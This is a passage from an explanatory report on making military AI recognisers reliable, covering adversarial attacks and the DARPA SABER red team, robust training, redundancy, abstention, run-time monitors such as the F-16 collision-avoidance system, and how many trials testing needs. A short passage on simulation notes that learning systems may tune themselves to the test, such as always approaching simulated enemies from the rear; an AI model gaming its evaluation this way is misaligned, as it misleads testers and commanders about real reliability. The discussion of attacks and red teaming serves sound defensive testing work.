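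A recogniser can also learn a misleading cue, which is harder to discover because the cue works in testing. Suppose 95 per cent of the launchers in the training images stand on gravel at a proving ground, while the trucks are on public roads. A recogniser that labelled anything on gravel as a launcher would find 95 per cent of the launchers. It would do just as well in testing if the test images came from the same collection, but it would then find almost no launchers on paved roads. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues reported a similar problem in medicine. A network trained to find pneumonia in chest X-rays could also identify which hospital system an X-ray came from. Pneumonia was much more common in some hospitals than in others, so the source of the image was a useful clue, and the network often did worse on X-rays from hospitals outside its training data.

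An enemy can create distribution shift on purpose. According to DARPA's *SABER*, an outline of a programme on attacks against battlefield AI, researchers showed as early as 2014 that someone who controls an AI system's input can manipulate its output. Later work confirmed that attackers could in theory corrupt training data or steal a model. Deception is worse than bad weather because the enemy chooses the conditions. Suppose a recogniser fails on 1 per cent of the ways a launcher can look. If launchers' appearances vary by chance, it will miss about one in 100. But an enemy who discovers one of the appearances it misses can give that appearance to all his launchers, raising the miss rate to nearly 100 per cent.

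*Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (Feldman, Dant and Massey, 2019) warned that an enemy can download a public model and study it for weaknesses. Developers who adapt such a model to military images usually change only a small part of the network, so its weaknesses would probably remain. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Nathaniel Bastian, SABER's programme manager, lists other targets besides the model, including the surroundings, the sensors, the data links and the pipeline that supplies training data.

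### Training for robustness

The most direct remedy is to train on harder examples. Engineers add images with haze, glare, dust and partly hidden vehicles, and photograph launchers on roads as well as gravel. To prepare the recogniser for deliberate attacks, they can use *adversarial training*. At each training step, an algorithm searches for the small alteration to an image that most increases the recogniser's error, and engineers then train the recogniser to label the altered image correctly.

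Mathematics can sometimes guarantee this resistance. A function has a Lipschitz constant *L* if changing its input by an amount *δ* never changes its output by more than *Lδ*. If a recogniser's score for "launcher" is 0.3 above the threshold and *L* is 2, no alteration smaller than 0.3/2, or 0.15, can change the label. The guarantee covers only small alterations, usually measured pixel by pixel, so it doesn't extend to a canvas cover, which changes a large part of the picture.

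The same reasoning suggests why robustness can lower ordinary accuracy. A recogniser that barely reacts to small changes may also ignore small differences that matter, such as the faint outline of launch tubes. Aleksander Madry and colleagues at MIT measured this loss of accuracy in 2017 on a standard collection of small colour photographs. In 2024 Brian Bartoldson and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, reported much better results on the same collection, using far more computation and artificially generated training images.

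| Training method | Unaltered images labelled correctly | Altered images labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (MIT, 2017) | 95% | 4% |
| Adversarial (MIT, 2017) | 87% | 46% |
| Adversarial (Livermore, 2024) | 94% | 74% |

With the 2017 methods, adversarial training loses 8 percentage points of accuracy on unaltered images and gains 42 on altered ones, so it is worth using only if the enemy alters more than about 16 per cent of the images. But a force that chooses ordinary training because attacks are rare gives the enemy a reason to attack more often. By 2024, adversarial training reduced ordinary accuracy only slightly, though the network still got one in four altered images wrong. The Livermore team estimated that people would get about one in ten wrong.

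These results come from thumbnail photographs in a laboratory, and there is much less evidence from the field. *DOD, International Partners Test Robotic Vehicles & Sensors in Joint Trial* (Cooper, 2024) describes a trial in South Australia in late 2023 in which scientists simulated electronic, optical and navigation attacks on American and British robotic ground vehicles. A Pentagon official said the exercise had helped to assess and reduce vulnerabilities, but the announcement gave no measure of how much. Most demonstrations of attacks also come from laboratories where, as DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) points out, researchers have complete control over the data and access to the AI's inner workings. An enemy seldom has either, and dust on a lens can also spoil an attacker's carefully designed pattern, so laboratory results may overstate the danger.

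### Redundancy

Aircraft designers install two or three of any component that must not fail. The same idea works for AI if the components fail at different times.

Suppose two detectors each miss 5 per cent of launchers, and the system raises an alert if either detects one. If their misses are independent, the system misses 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 per cent, of launchers, which is one-twentieth of the miss rate of a single detector.

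Now suppose that a fifth of each detector's misses share a cause, such as thick smoke. That fifth is 1 per cent of all launchers, and both detectors miss every one of them. Each detector separately misses another 4 per cent, and those misses coincide by chance in 0.04 × 0.04 of cases, or 0.16 per cent. Together the two detectors miss about 1.2 per cent, nearly five times the figure for independent detectors. If *m* is each detector's miss rate and *s* the share of its misses with a common cause, the joint rate is approximately

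*sm* + ((1 − *s*)*m*)².

A third detector with the same weakness to smoke would almost eliminate the misses that smoke doesn't cause, but smoke would still hide 1 per cent of launchers from all three. After the second detector, it is better to spend money on a different kind of sensor than on more copies.

A second detector affects how many launchers are missed, but it also adds its own false alarms. In the previous section's quiet province, 20 of every 1,000 objects are targets. The figures in the table rest on the assumptions that each detector wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 980 and that a fifth of the false alarms also share a cause.

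| Rule for raising an alert | Targets found (of 20) | Other objects wrongly flagged (of 980) | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector only | 19.0 | 49 | 28% |
| Either of two detectors | 19.8 | 87 | 19% |
| Both detectors together | 18.2 | 11 | 62% |

The "either" rule finds less than one extra target and adds 38 false alerts. An analyst worried about missing a launcher might accept that. For a system that cues a weapon, the "both" rule is far better, although it misses more targets than a single detector.

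Feldman and colleagues saw shared failures as a general problem for military AI. There is often only one "best" model for a given set of data, so everyone uses it, and it becomes a single point of failure. They wanted forces to develop diverse models for the same task and to rebuild them regularly. This is expensive, and it means using some models that perform worse than the best one. It also protects against shared failures less than it seems to, because two networks with different designs may learn the same misleading cue if engineers train them on the same data.

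Using different sensors is a better way to get independence, but an enemy will look for an attack that defeats them all. SABER's test vehicles combine colour cameras with lidar (which measures distance with laser light), and its drones combine colour and thermal cameras. When a prospective bidder asked whether SABER's attackers would have to defeat one sensor or several, DARPA answered in its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) that they will need to consider effects on multiple sensors. That is the right test, because a vehicle's two sensors protect it only to the extent that the same attack doesn't work on both.

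A programme office can measure the overlap if testers record which launchers both detectors missed. In 2,000 trials with a launcher present, the expected number of joint misses is 5 if the detectors fail independently and 23 in the example with a shared cause. The office can't tell these cases apart if the contractor reports only each detector's own miss rate.

### Abstention

A system can also decline to answer and pass the case to a person. Engineers can set a minimum score for each label, below which the system abstains.

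Suppose a recogniser is right in 90 per cent of cases. If it is allowed to abstain, it answers only 70 per cent of cases but is right in 97 per cent of those.

| Of 1,000 cases | Number | Recogniser right | Recogniser wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept by the recogniser | 700 | 679 | 21 |
| Handed to people | 300 | 221 | 79 |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 100 |

The recogniser would have been right in only 221 of the 300 cases it hands over, or about 74 per cent, so people receive the hard cases. If they get 85 per cent of them right, the total number of correct answers rises from 900 to 934. If they get 70 per cent right, it falls to 889, and the brigade would have done better if the recogniser had never abstained.

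An average over a whole test set, like the 84 per cent for Maven's analysts, doesn't show which of these will happen. Haze that causes a recogniser to make mistakes also makes the same picture harder for a person to read. People are more likely to improve on the recogniser if they have information it lacks, such as footage from a second drone or an intercepted radio message. Testers should therefore score people on the cases the recogniser hands over, with the sources and time they would have in real operations.

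The main drawback is the time a person needs to handle the uncertain cases. At 72 seconds each, the pace derived in the previous section from the Maven targeting goal, 300 cases would take one person six hours. If the brigade moves into a forest and the share of uncertain cases doubles, the same person would have twelve hours of work, probably when everyone is already busy. An enemy could also deliberately overload that person by presenting the system with many ambiguous objects.

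Abstention also depends on the score falling when the recogniser is likely to be wrong, and under distribution shift it may not. A network that has never seen a combine harvester may call it a launcher with great confidence. Engineers can add a separate check of whether an image resembles the training data at all, and abstain if it doesn't. The check helps with harvesters, but it is a learned or statistical component too, with its own misses. (How the score or the refusal should appear to the operator is a separate design problem.)

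A contractor may leave abstention out because the usual measure of accuracy penalises it. In September 2025 OpenAI compared two of its language models on short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, declined 1 per cent of the questions, answered 24 per cent correctly and got 75 per cent wrong. A small version of GPT-5 declined 52 per cent, answered 22 per cent correctly and got 26 per cent wrong. The older model scored two points higher on accuracy, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. A requirement that lets a system abstain therefore needs to specify at least two numbers, the minimum share of cases the system must answer and the maximum error rate among those answers.

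### Run-time monitors

Robust training, redundancy and abstention all make errors rarer, but none of them firmly limits what an error can do. A run-time monitor sometimes can. It is a simpler, separately checked mechanism that switches to a safe fallback when the system is about to leave preset bounds. Engineers then have to prove that the monitor will detect danger in time and that the fallback will work, but not that the AI component is correct.

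The best example has no AI in it. The US Air Force began installing the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System in its F-16 fighters in 2014, to save pilots who pass out or lose track of the ground. It works like this:

1. Many times a second, a computer takes the aircraft's position, speed and attitude, and looks up the surrounding terrain in a stored digital map.
2. It calculates the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now, by rolling upright and then pulling up at about five times the force of gravity.
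3. It compares that path with the terrain, plus a safety margin.
4. As long as the path clears the terrain, the computer leaves the controls alone.
5. When the path is about to touch the margin, the computer takes over, flies the recovery and then returns control to the pilot.

The calculation in the second step decides when to act. If the aircraft is sinking at *v* metres a second, rolls upright in *t* seconds and then slows its descent by *a* metres per second every second, it loses a height of roughly

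*vt* + *v*²/(2*a*).

An aircraft sinking at 100 metres a second loses 100 metres during a one-second roll. A five-g pull then leaves about four g, or 39 metres per second squared, to stop the descent, and the aircraft loses another 130 metres before it levels out. The recovery therefore has to begin about 230 metres above the ground, plus the margin. If the aircraft sinks twice as fast, it needs roughly three times the height.

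A monitor that takes control to stop an aircraft from hitting the ground must act in time to prevent the crash, but acting too early will spoil a low attack run and lead pilots to switch it off. The system's designers therefore put doing no harm first, not impeding the pilot second, and avoiding collisions third. Public accounts credit it with saving more than ten pilots. In 2016, a student passed out in a hard turn over Arizona, and the system pulled his aircraft out of the dive while his instructor was shouting at him over the radio to recover.

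The X-62A applies the same principle to AI. It is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School modified so that experimental software can fly it. The software sends its commands through a separate flight computer, which checks them and the aircraft's motion against preset limits. If the aircraft goes outside those limits, the computer disconnects the software and a safety pilot takes over. The pilot can also disconnect the software at any time.

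This let DARPA run tests that would otherwise have been reckless. In April 2024 the agency announced that AI had flown the X-62A in mock dogfights against a crewed F-16 in September 2023, coming within 2,000 feet of it at a combined 1,200 miles an hour. The safety pilots never had to use their switch in those fights. Engineers made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights. That pace would have been very hard to justify if safety had depended on fully checking each new version of the AI.

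The flights are better evidence for the safeguards than for the AI. Twenty-one flights are too few to show that dangerous behaviour is rare, especially when the software keeps changing. DARPA did not publish who won. The flights also relied on a trained pilot in the cockpit, so they don't show that the monitor alone would keep an uncrewed aircraft safe.

A vehicle recogniser is harder to protect in this way. A simple program can check height against a map, but none can check whether a vehicle is a launcher; if one could, the brigade would not need the recogniser. A monitor can still confirm that the drone is within its permitted area and time, that the camera is working, and that the object is not implausibly large or on a list of protected sites. These checks would stop some disastrous errors, but not the ordinary error of mistaking a truck for a launcher when the truck is a plausible size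 and in a permitted place.

### When stopping is dangerous

For an aircraft about to hit a hill, the safe fallback is obvious. In combat, most fallbacks are safe only in some circumstances.

| System | Usual fallback | When it becomes dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft near the ground | Climb | Enemy air defences can see it above the hills |
| Driverless supply truck | Stop | It is under fire or blocks the road |
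| Drone that has lost its radio link | Fly home | The enemy can follow it to the crew |
| Ship's missile defence | Hold fire | A missile is on its way |

In a DARPA demonstration at Fort Knox, Kentucky, in October 2026, four driverless vehicles searched for targets as a team. OKDIARIO's *Cuatro vehículos autónomos de DARPA buscan objetivos solos en Fort Knox* reports that the lead vehicle detected a possible target halfway up a hill and stopped to await orders, the usual choice for a ground vehicle, while two others moved up to cover it. The operator received each detection as a cropped image. The vehicles moved and detected targets on their own, but a human had to approve any shot, as Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* also reports.

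Waiting for the operator is the right default for a decision to fire, consistent with Directive 3000.09, but it may be a poor default for movement. Unlike on a firing range, a vehicle waiting on a hillside in a war may have someone aiming at it, and jamming may prevent its orders from arriving. Feldman and colleagues insisted that military AI must be able to indicate low confidence and "cannot simply freeze". The designer should therefore separate the two fallbacks, so that a vehicle with no orders holds its fire but moves to cover.

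Unnecessary stops add up as well. If each truck in a ten-truck column makes one unnecessary stop every 20 hours of driving, and one stopped truck holds up the rest, the column halts every two hours on average. An enemy who learns what triggers a stop can choose where the column halts.

Since the best fallback depends on the mission, the commander should help choose it beforehand. Feldman and colleagues describe a precedent in the US Navy's Aegis air-defence system. Before each deployment, a board of officers and senior enlisted crew reviews the mission and prepares packages of semi-automatic and automatic behaviour, which the captain can activate. An army could do the same for a convoy, with "stop" as the fallback on a road it controls and "keep going to the next cover" on one it doesn't. This would require more testing, because every fallback has to work, and someone might leave the peacetime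 setting on.

### What defence research has shown so far

Two DARPA programmes target the biggest gaps in making AI components reliable. Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ) seeks mathematical guarantees of what an AI model can do, and SABER aims to find out how well attacks on AI work in the field. Neither has published results that would give a commander more reason to trust a particular system.

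DARPA's AIQ programme started from the premise, stated in *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (2024), that methods for guaranteeing what AI systems can do, and when and why, "do not currently exist". Test scores alone don't provide such guarantees. DARPA's *AIQ* observes that there is no reason to expect a model to give the same answers when someone rewords the questions. Mathematicians on the programme therefore try to predict how a model will perform on untested cases, and separate teams check the predictions. One target is to predict results on individual problems to within 5 per cent of the measured value.

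That would be a scientific advance, but the margin matters to a commander. If a model is right 90 per cent of the time, a prediction anywhere from 85.5 to 94.5 per cent would meet the target, so the predicted error rate could be as low as 5.5 per cent or as high as 14.5 when the true rate is 10. The programme also evaluates its methods on openly available language and image models, such as Meta's Llama, so someone would still have to show that the methods work for a military recogniser facing an enemy.

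The programme is young. SAM Daily's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* (2025) records a contract with the research institute SRI International dated 15 May 2025. If the first of the programme's two 18-month phases began then, it would run until about November 2026. Kitware, a company that tests the mathematicians' predictions, described its work so far in *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (December 2025). It had designed a testing toolkit and written a workshop paper on "evaluation cards", which record what developers claim for a model and under what constraints. The cards could be useful even if the mathematics falls short, because they make the claims specific enough for a test to refute.

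SABER is building a *red team*, a group that attacks a system as an enemy would to find its weaknesses. It plans four months of preparation, nine months of exercises against driverless ground vehicles, nine more against drones, and a short period to write up the lessons. DARPA asked for proposals by May 2025, and SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026) lists a contract of about $3.9 million with BAE Systems dated 1 February 2026. If the programme started then, the ground exercises would run from June 2026 to about February 2027 and the drone exercises until late 2027. Other contractors may have started earlier. So far, SABER's main public finding is the premise DARPA started with, that the operational security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown".

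Another DARPA programme, CLARA, tries to make more of a system checkable. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA researchers ask industry for high-assurance artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning* explains that CLARA combines machine learning with automated reasoning, in which software draws conclusions from explicit rules. It does this because machine learning alone is hard to explain and verify. If it works, engineers could check more than the physical limits that a monitor enforces today. But rules about launchers still depend on a recogniser to identify what is in the picture, and it can be wrong.

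In June 2026 DARPA and the US National Science Foundation published a list of 15 research challenges that frontier AI companies and chief AI officers from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies had agreed on. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) groups them under three headings: making AI understandable to people, keeping its behaviour within verifiable bounds, and making it withstand deliberate attack. Until that research produces something engineers can use, a programme office must rely mainly on tests of its own system to show that a recogniser will work in a new place or against a new trick.

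## Testing how reliable the system is before it is fielded

Testers measure an AI component's reliability by giving it cases whose answers they already know and counting how often it is wrong. A convincing estimate of the error rate can take thousands of trials, and it applies only to conditions like those in the test.

The main American procedure is the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), written for government test teams. The department called it an initial release and left fuller coverage of generative AI to later ones. It begins by admitting that comprehensive testing is "no longer feasible" for many AI components. Testers of an aircraft can measure its performance at selected heights and speeds and estimate the values in between, because performance usually changes smoothly. They also know from physics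 where it doesn't, such as near the speed of sound. Nobody has a comparable theory of where a recogniser's performance will suddenly drop, so estimates between test points tend to make its performance look more predictable than it is.

### Component, system and crew

The guidebook has four steps. Before fielding, testers check the data, then the trained model, then the system that contains the model, and they keep tracking performance once the system is fielded.

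| Stage | What testers run | What a good result establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component | The recogniser alone, on labelled images it has not trained on | How often it labels images like these correctly | Whether the war will look like the images |
| Integrated system | The recogniser with its camera, data link, computer and monitor | That the parts work together in real time | Whether soldiers can use it well |
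| Operational trial | The whole system with ordinary crews, as close to combat as possible | That crews can accomplish the mission with it | Rare failures and enemy tricks nobody tried |

Component tests are quick to run, since a computer can label thousands of stored images in a short time. Developers typically set aside 10 to 30 per cent of their data for testing and don't train on it. But they still see the test scores, and choosing a version by its score makes the system look more accurate than it is. Suppose a contractor builds 20 versions of the recogniser, each right 90 per cent of the time, and scores them all on the same 300 images. If the versions make unrelated errors, the best will score about 93 per cent by luck. The contractor will deliver that version, but it will still be right only 90 per cent of the time on new images. Outside testers can avoid this problem by keeping a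 separate set of images that the developers never use.

Testers also have to decide how different the test images should be from the training images. The Department of Defense warns that if the two sets are closely alike, the result won't apply to conditions the model will be used in but wasn't trained on. If they are too different, the model may fail and testers will learn little. Researchers are still working out how to measure similarity, so for now someone who knows the mission has to judge. For the brigade's recogniser, a sensible choice might be images of the same region and types of vehicle, taken in a different month with a different camera.

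Government testers may not have that choice. Standard contract language about data and software mostly predates the recent surge in machine learning, and may not cover the training data or the model. Without rights to these, testers may have to test the finished product without being able to test the recogniser separately.

Once the component has passed, engineers install it in the larger system, preferably in stages. They can run it first in a fully simulated system, then with some real hardware, then in a prototype and finally in something close to the production model. If a fault appears after one change, they have a fair idea where to look.

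A system can be less reliable than any of its components. Suppose the recogniser is right 97 per cent of the time when it gets a usable image, the camera and data link deliver a usable image 95 per cent of the time, and the label reaches the right screen in time 99 per cent of the time. If these failures are independent, the system works 0.97 × 0.95 × 0.99, or about 91 per cent, of the time. The same calculation can set a target for the recogniser. If the other two figures stay the same, it must be right about 96 per cent of the time for the whole system to work 90 per cent of the time.

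The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) describes a fundamental problem. Testers struggle to determine what requirements a model should meet on its own and what requirements the system containing it should meet. Multiplying the components' reliabilities gives the system's reliability only in simple cases, because components can fail together. Haze, for example, can spoil the image and confuse the recogniser at the same time. A run-time monitor helps the system but adds to the testers' work, because they have to show that it detects when the component is unreliable and switches in time to a fallback that can do the job.

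In an operational trial, crews use the system to carry out a mission. The Department of Defense wants these crews to be representative soldiers, not engineers, contractors or "golden" crews, whose skill would make the system look better than it is. Testers should see how crews cope with sudden peaks in workload, and leave part of the trial unscripted, because people and machines together do things that nobody planned. They also need to record why a crew acted, since there will be too few missions to judge by results alone. If a crew picks out the right vehicle because the range staff parked a fire engine beside it, that success is not evidence that the recogniser works.

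The National Academies concluded that AI testing needs much deeper and more continuous cooperation among designers, testers and operators than traditional testing does. They also found that nobody below the Secretary of the Air Force and the service chiefs had the authority to make the necessary changes across the department, and recommended putting one senior official in charge. Close cooperation should catch bad requirements early, but it could also make testers less independent. After two years together, the contractor will know what kinds of tests the testers tend to use. The testers and the contractor can reasonably share writing requirements and building instruments, as long as the testers keep the final test cases to themselves.

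### How many trials

Suppose a brigade flies 16 missions with the system and all of them succeed. If the system's reliability is *R* and the missions are independent, the chance of *n* successes in a row is *R*ⁿ. A system with a reliability of 0.90 would succeed in all 16 about 19 per cent of the time. The 16 successes are therefore fairly good evidence that the reliability is at least 0.90, but a slightly worse system could have produced them by luck.

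Testers can choose how much luck to allow. If they want confidence *C*, they need a run of successes so long that a system just short of the claim would manage it no more than 1 − *C* of the time:

*R*ⁿ ≤ 1 − *C*.

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln *R*, which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives the smallest number of trials:

*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*), rounded up.

| Reliability claimed | Confidence wanted | Trials needed with no failures |
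|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 80% | 16 |
| 0.90 | 95% | 29 |
| 0.99 | 95% | 299 |
| 0.999 | 95% | 2,995 |

At 95 per cent confidence, the number of trials a system must complete without failure is roughly three divided by the failure rate the requirement allows. Each extra nine in the required reliability, such as going from 99 to 99.9 per cent, therefore requires about ten times as many trials. The 95 per cent confidence means that a system just short of the requirement would pass the test at most one time in 20, which is different from a 95 per cent probability that this system meets the requirement.

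If the plan allows one failure, the test needs about 473 trials instead of 299. Testers have to decide how many failures to allow before they start. If they plan for 299 trials, see one failure and then add 174 more, the system gets a second chance to pass, and a system with reliability just below 0.99 would pass nearly 8 per cent of the time instead of 5.

The test can also fail a good system. A system with a reliability of 0.995 fails half as often as the requirement of 0.99 allows, but it has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. To have a 90 per cent chance, a system would have to fail only about once in 2,800 uses. A programme that can run more trials should plan a longer test that tolerates several failures, because it separates good systems from bad ones more reliably.

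All these figures are for one set of conditions. To show a reliability of 0.99 separately in ten conditions, testers need 299 trials in each, or 2,990 in total. If they can run only about 299 in total and spread them evenly, each condition gets 29 or 30, enough to support a claim of 0.90. Pooling the conditions into one figure can hide poor performance in some of them. Military Times, citing Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, reports that Project Maven's accuracy was about 60 per cent overall but fell below 30 per cent in adverse conditions such as bad weather.

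### What the count depends on

The formula holds only if the trials are independent, the system stays the same throughout, and the test conditions are a fair sample of those in which people will use it.

Test results can easily fail to be independent, because a range may have only a few launchers. Ten seconds of video at 30 frames a second supply 300 images of one launcher, but if the recogniser gets the first right, it will probably get the next one right too. A standard approximation for the number of independent trials is the number of images divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of images of each vehicle and *r* is the correlation between results for the same vehicle. With 20 images per vehicle and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 10.5, so 299 images are worth about 28 independent trials and support a reliability of only about 0.90, rather than 0.99.

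Keeping the system the same is simpler in principle. The National Academies point out that most current models don't learn in the field. But if engineers retrain the recogniser after the 200th trial, those 200 results describe the old version. The testers then need to run regression tests, which repeat earlier tests to check that nothing has got worse. The Department of Defense expects retraining to be so frequent that it calls fixed test configurations "a thing of the past", which makes it even more important to record which version produced each result.

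An Air Force experiment shows how accuracy can drop when the conditions of use differ from those a system has learned. In Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official, describes an experimental target recognition program. It worked well in ideal conditions, when its data came from a sensor that viewed one surface-to-surface missile from the side and above. The Air Force then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said that with this data the program was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time". (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Radar Sweep* picked up the story on 13 December 2021.)

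The 90 per cent in the headline was the program's confidence in its own answers, not an earlier test score or a figure that Simpson said its users believed. Retellings have confused these. Military Times also describes the 25 per cent as accuracy "in real conditions", but Simpson was describing a test with a second sensor. He blamed the training data, and was more worried by the program's misplaced confidence than by its low accuracy. Defense One doesn't report how many images the Air Force used, so the 25 per cent is only a rough figure.

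More images from the first sensor would not have exposed the weakness. The program might have passed 299 or even 2,995 of them. A small batch from the second sensor would have been enough. If a program is right 90 per cent of the time, the chance that it gets five or fewer right out of 20 is less than one in a billion. Supporting a claim of high reliability takes hundreds of trials, but a handful can refute a claim that is badly wrong. Testers should try a few cases in each unfamiliar condition before they run hundreds in a familiar one.

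### Searching for the worst case

Because an enemy will choose his disguises deliberately, not at random, the Department of Defense wants testers to measure average and worst-case performance separately, usually by different methods. Testers estimate average performance by sampling the conditions they expect. They then search for the worst case, often with an algorithm that alters a scene, checks whether the recogniser's score falls, and continues in whichever direction lowered it most.

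If the recogniser fails on one input in 1,000, a random test of 299 inputs has about a 26 per cent chance of including a failure. A good search may find one much sooner, but it doesn't measure how often failures will occur. If red-teamers find six failures in 400 attempts, they have found six ways to defeat the recogniser, but this doesn't show that it fails 1.5 per cent of the time in ordinary use. If they find none, the recogniser may be robust or the red team may be weak. Commanders need to be told separately how often the system fails in expected conditions and what red-teamers acting as a determined enemy were able to do to it.

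### Claims too high to test

In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli, then at NASA, examined software whose failure could kill people, such as an airliner's flight controls. A typical target for such software is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the software meets this target, testers would need to run it for about three billion hours, or more than 300,000 years, without a failure. Testing a thousand copies side by side would still take more than 300 years.

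Butler and Finelli also rejected two shortcuts. One was to extrapolate reliability from the rate at which engineers find and fix faults, but this still requires far too much testing. The other was to let several separately written programs vote, but nobody could show by experiment that their failures were independent enough.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year. Suppose someone starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate and then watches it run for *t* hours without failing. On one common way of representing that ignorance, the probability that it will run for another *s* hours without failing is

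*t* / (*t* + *s*).

After 100 faultless hours, there is a 91 per cent chance of ten more but only an even chance of another 100.

Most military recognisers are nowhere near the levels of reliability that are too high to verify by testing. Tests can check a claim that one labels 90 or 99 per cent of vehicles correctly. Verification becomes a problem when an AI component flies an aircraft over a town, when a weapon can fire without an operator's approval, or when a system makes a great many decisions. At 1,000 decisions an hour, a reliability of 0.999 still means an average of one error every hour.

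The obvious reply is that testers seldom start from ignorance. They know how engineers built the system and how similar systems performed. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that such evidence helps, but doubted that it could justify the most extreme claims. In 2019 Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and colleagues, writing about self-driving cars, showed how to use it while being pessimistic about whatever it leaves open. A simplified version of the method works like this:

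1. The requirement is a reliability of *R*, say 0.999, and engineers aim for a higher figure, *G*, say 0.9999.
2. Before the test, assessors judge from the earlier evidence that there is a probability *q* that the engineers reached *G*.
3. They assume the worst about the remaining probability, 1 − *q*: that the reliability is only just below *R*, where failures are rarest and so hardest to catch.
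4. Each success in the test then multiplies the odds in the system's favour by *G*/*R*.

After *n* successes without a failure, the odds that the system meets the requirement are

*q*/(1 − *q*) × (*G*/*R*)ⁿ.

A probability of 95 per cent corresponds to odds of 19 to 1. In this example each success raises the odds by only 0.09 per cent, so the starting odds matter a great deal.

| Probability before testing that engineers reached 0.9999 | Trials needed with no failures |
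|---|---|
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 80% | 1,731 |
| 90% | 830 |

The simple formula required 2,995 trials, but the comparison is loose because this method also gives a probability that the system meets its requirement. Earlier evidence no better than a coin toss doesn't reduce the testing needed, while strong evidence reduces it by nearly three-quarters, which still leaves a lot to do.

The dispute is therefore about how anyone could justify the 90 per cent. For conventional software, engineers may be able to cite a long record of similar programs and detailed checks of the code. This is much harder for a learned component, because no theory predicts where it will fail. Mathematical proof can sometimes help by showing that a network never produces a particular dangerous output. The Department of Defense cites a tool that verified safety properties of a network with 10,000 neurons, a size that is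 useful for some applications but far smaller than a large language model. The run-time monitor is often a better candidate, because it may be simple enough to justify high confidence before testing even if the component it monitors is not.

### Simulated and live trials

Few programmes can stage 2,995 live trials, which would cost about $15 million if each drone sortie against real vehicles cost $5,000. A simulator can run the same number far more cheaply, and can include events that nobody would stage, such as a collision or a massed missile attack. The Department of Defense quotes advice from the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers, to explore thousands of cases in simulation and then use live tests to check that the real system behaves the same way near the limits of its performance.

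Simulated tests are harder to trust when the system being tested uses AI. An image-recognition system may respond to details that people ignore, such as the texture a simulator gives to painted metal, so it may perform better or worse in simulation than on real images. Small errors in the timing of sensor inputs can also change how a system behaves. A simulator approved for testing conventional weapons will probably need new checks before anyone uses it to test AI. The Department of Defense, summarising advice from its chief AI office, considers current simulations "not yet ready" for testing AI in realistic missions.

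Suppose a system succeeds in 99.9 per cent of simulated runs, but 2 per cent of real situations contain something the simulator lacks. If nobody knows how the system behaves in those situations, its real reliability could be as low as 97.9 per cent, and more simulated runs would not reduce that uncertainty.

Live trials can check the simulator, but only roughly if testers just count successes. A system that succeeds in all 30 live trials could have a reliability of 0.999 or of 0.91. Testers learn more from each trial if they compare details. For example, they can film a launcher in a wood, recreate the scene in the simulator and see whether the recogniser gives both versions a similar score. A large difference would reveal a flaw in the simulator even if the recogniser labelled both correctly.

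Designers also tend to tune a system to the test it will face. A simulator makes this easy, because a contractor with a copy can practise on it as often as it likes. AI that learns by trial and error may tune itself to the test even if its designers don't intend it to. If simulated enemies never look behind them, for example, a driverless vehicle may learn to approach from the rear every time. Systems can also be tuned to live ranges, particularly if the launchers are always in the same places.

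A system can also pass without improving if it is tested repeatedly. A system just short of 0.99 has a 5 per cent chance of passing the 299-trial test once, but about a 22 per cent chance of passing at least once in five attempts. Testers therefore need to count failed attempts as well as vary the scenes. Simulation is most useful for finding failures and choosing which live trials to run. If testers can reproduce a simulated failure on the range, they have strong evidence of a fault. A simulation with no failures is only weak evidence of reliability until live trials have checked the simulator in similar conditions.

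### When trials go wrong

In May 2025 the US Navy tried to launch 30 drone boats that relied on Lattice, autonomy software from the American defence company Anduril. The Wall Street Journal, excerpted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, reported that the boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled. They became a potential hazard to other vessels in the exercise, and personnel were still towing them to shore at nine the next morning. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* says more than a dozen boats idled.

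The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. But in a follow-up report, four sailors accused company representatives of giving the military misleading guidance, and warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless the software configuration was immediately corrected and vetted.

Anduril responded to coverage of this and other incidents in a blog post, writing "We do fail … a lot", according to The Daily Upside. Semafor reports that the company defends the incidents as innovation by trial and error.

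The company has a point, because finding faults is one of the main purposes of a trial, and if the Navy punished every fault, contractors would learn to choose easy tests. But that defence is strongest when a failure does little harm and an earlier, cheaper test could not have found it. Idling is a common safe fallback, but these boats idled in a place where an idle boat was a hazard. The Navy should have asked whether a simulator or two boats beside a pier would have exposed the fault. The published accounts don't explain it in enough detail to tell.

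Because all 30 boats relied on the same software, a perfect launch would have been closer to one successful trial than to 30 independent ones.

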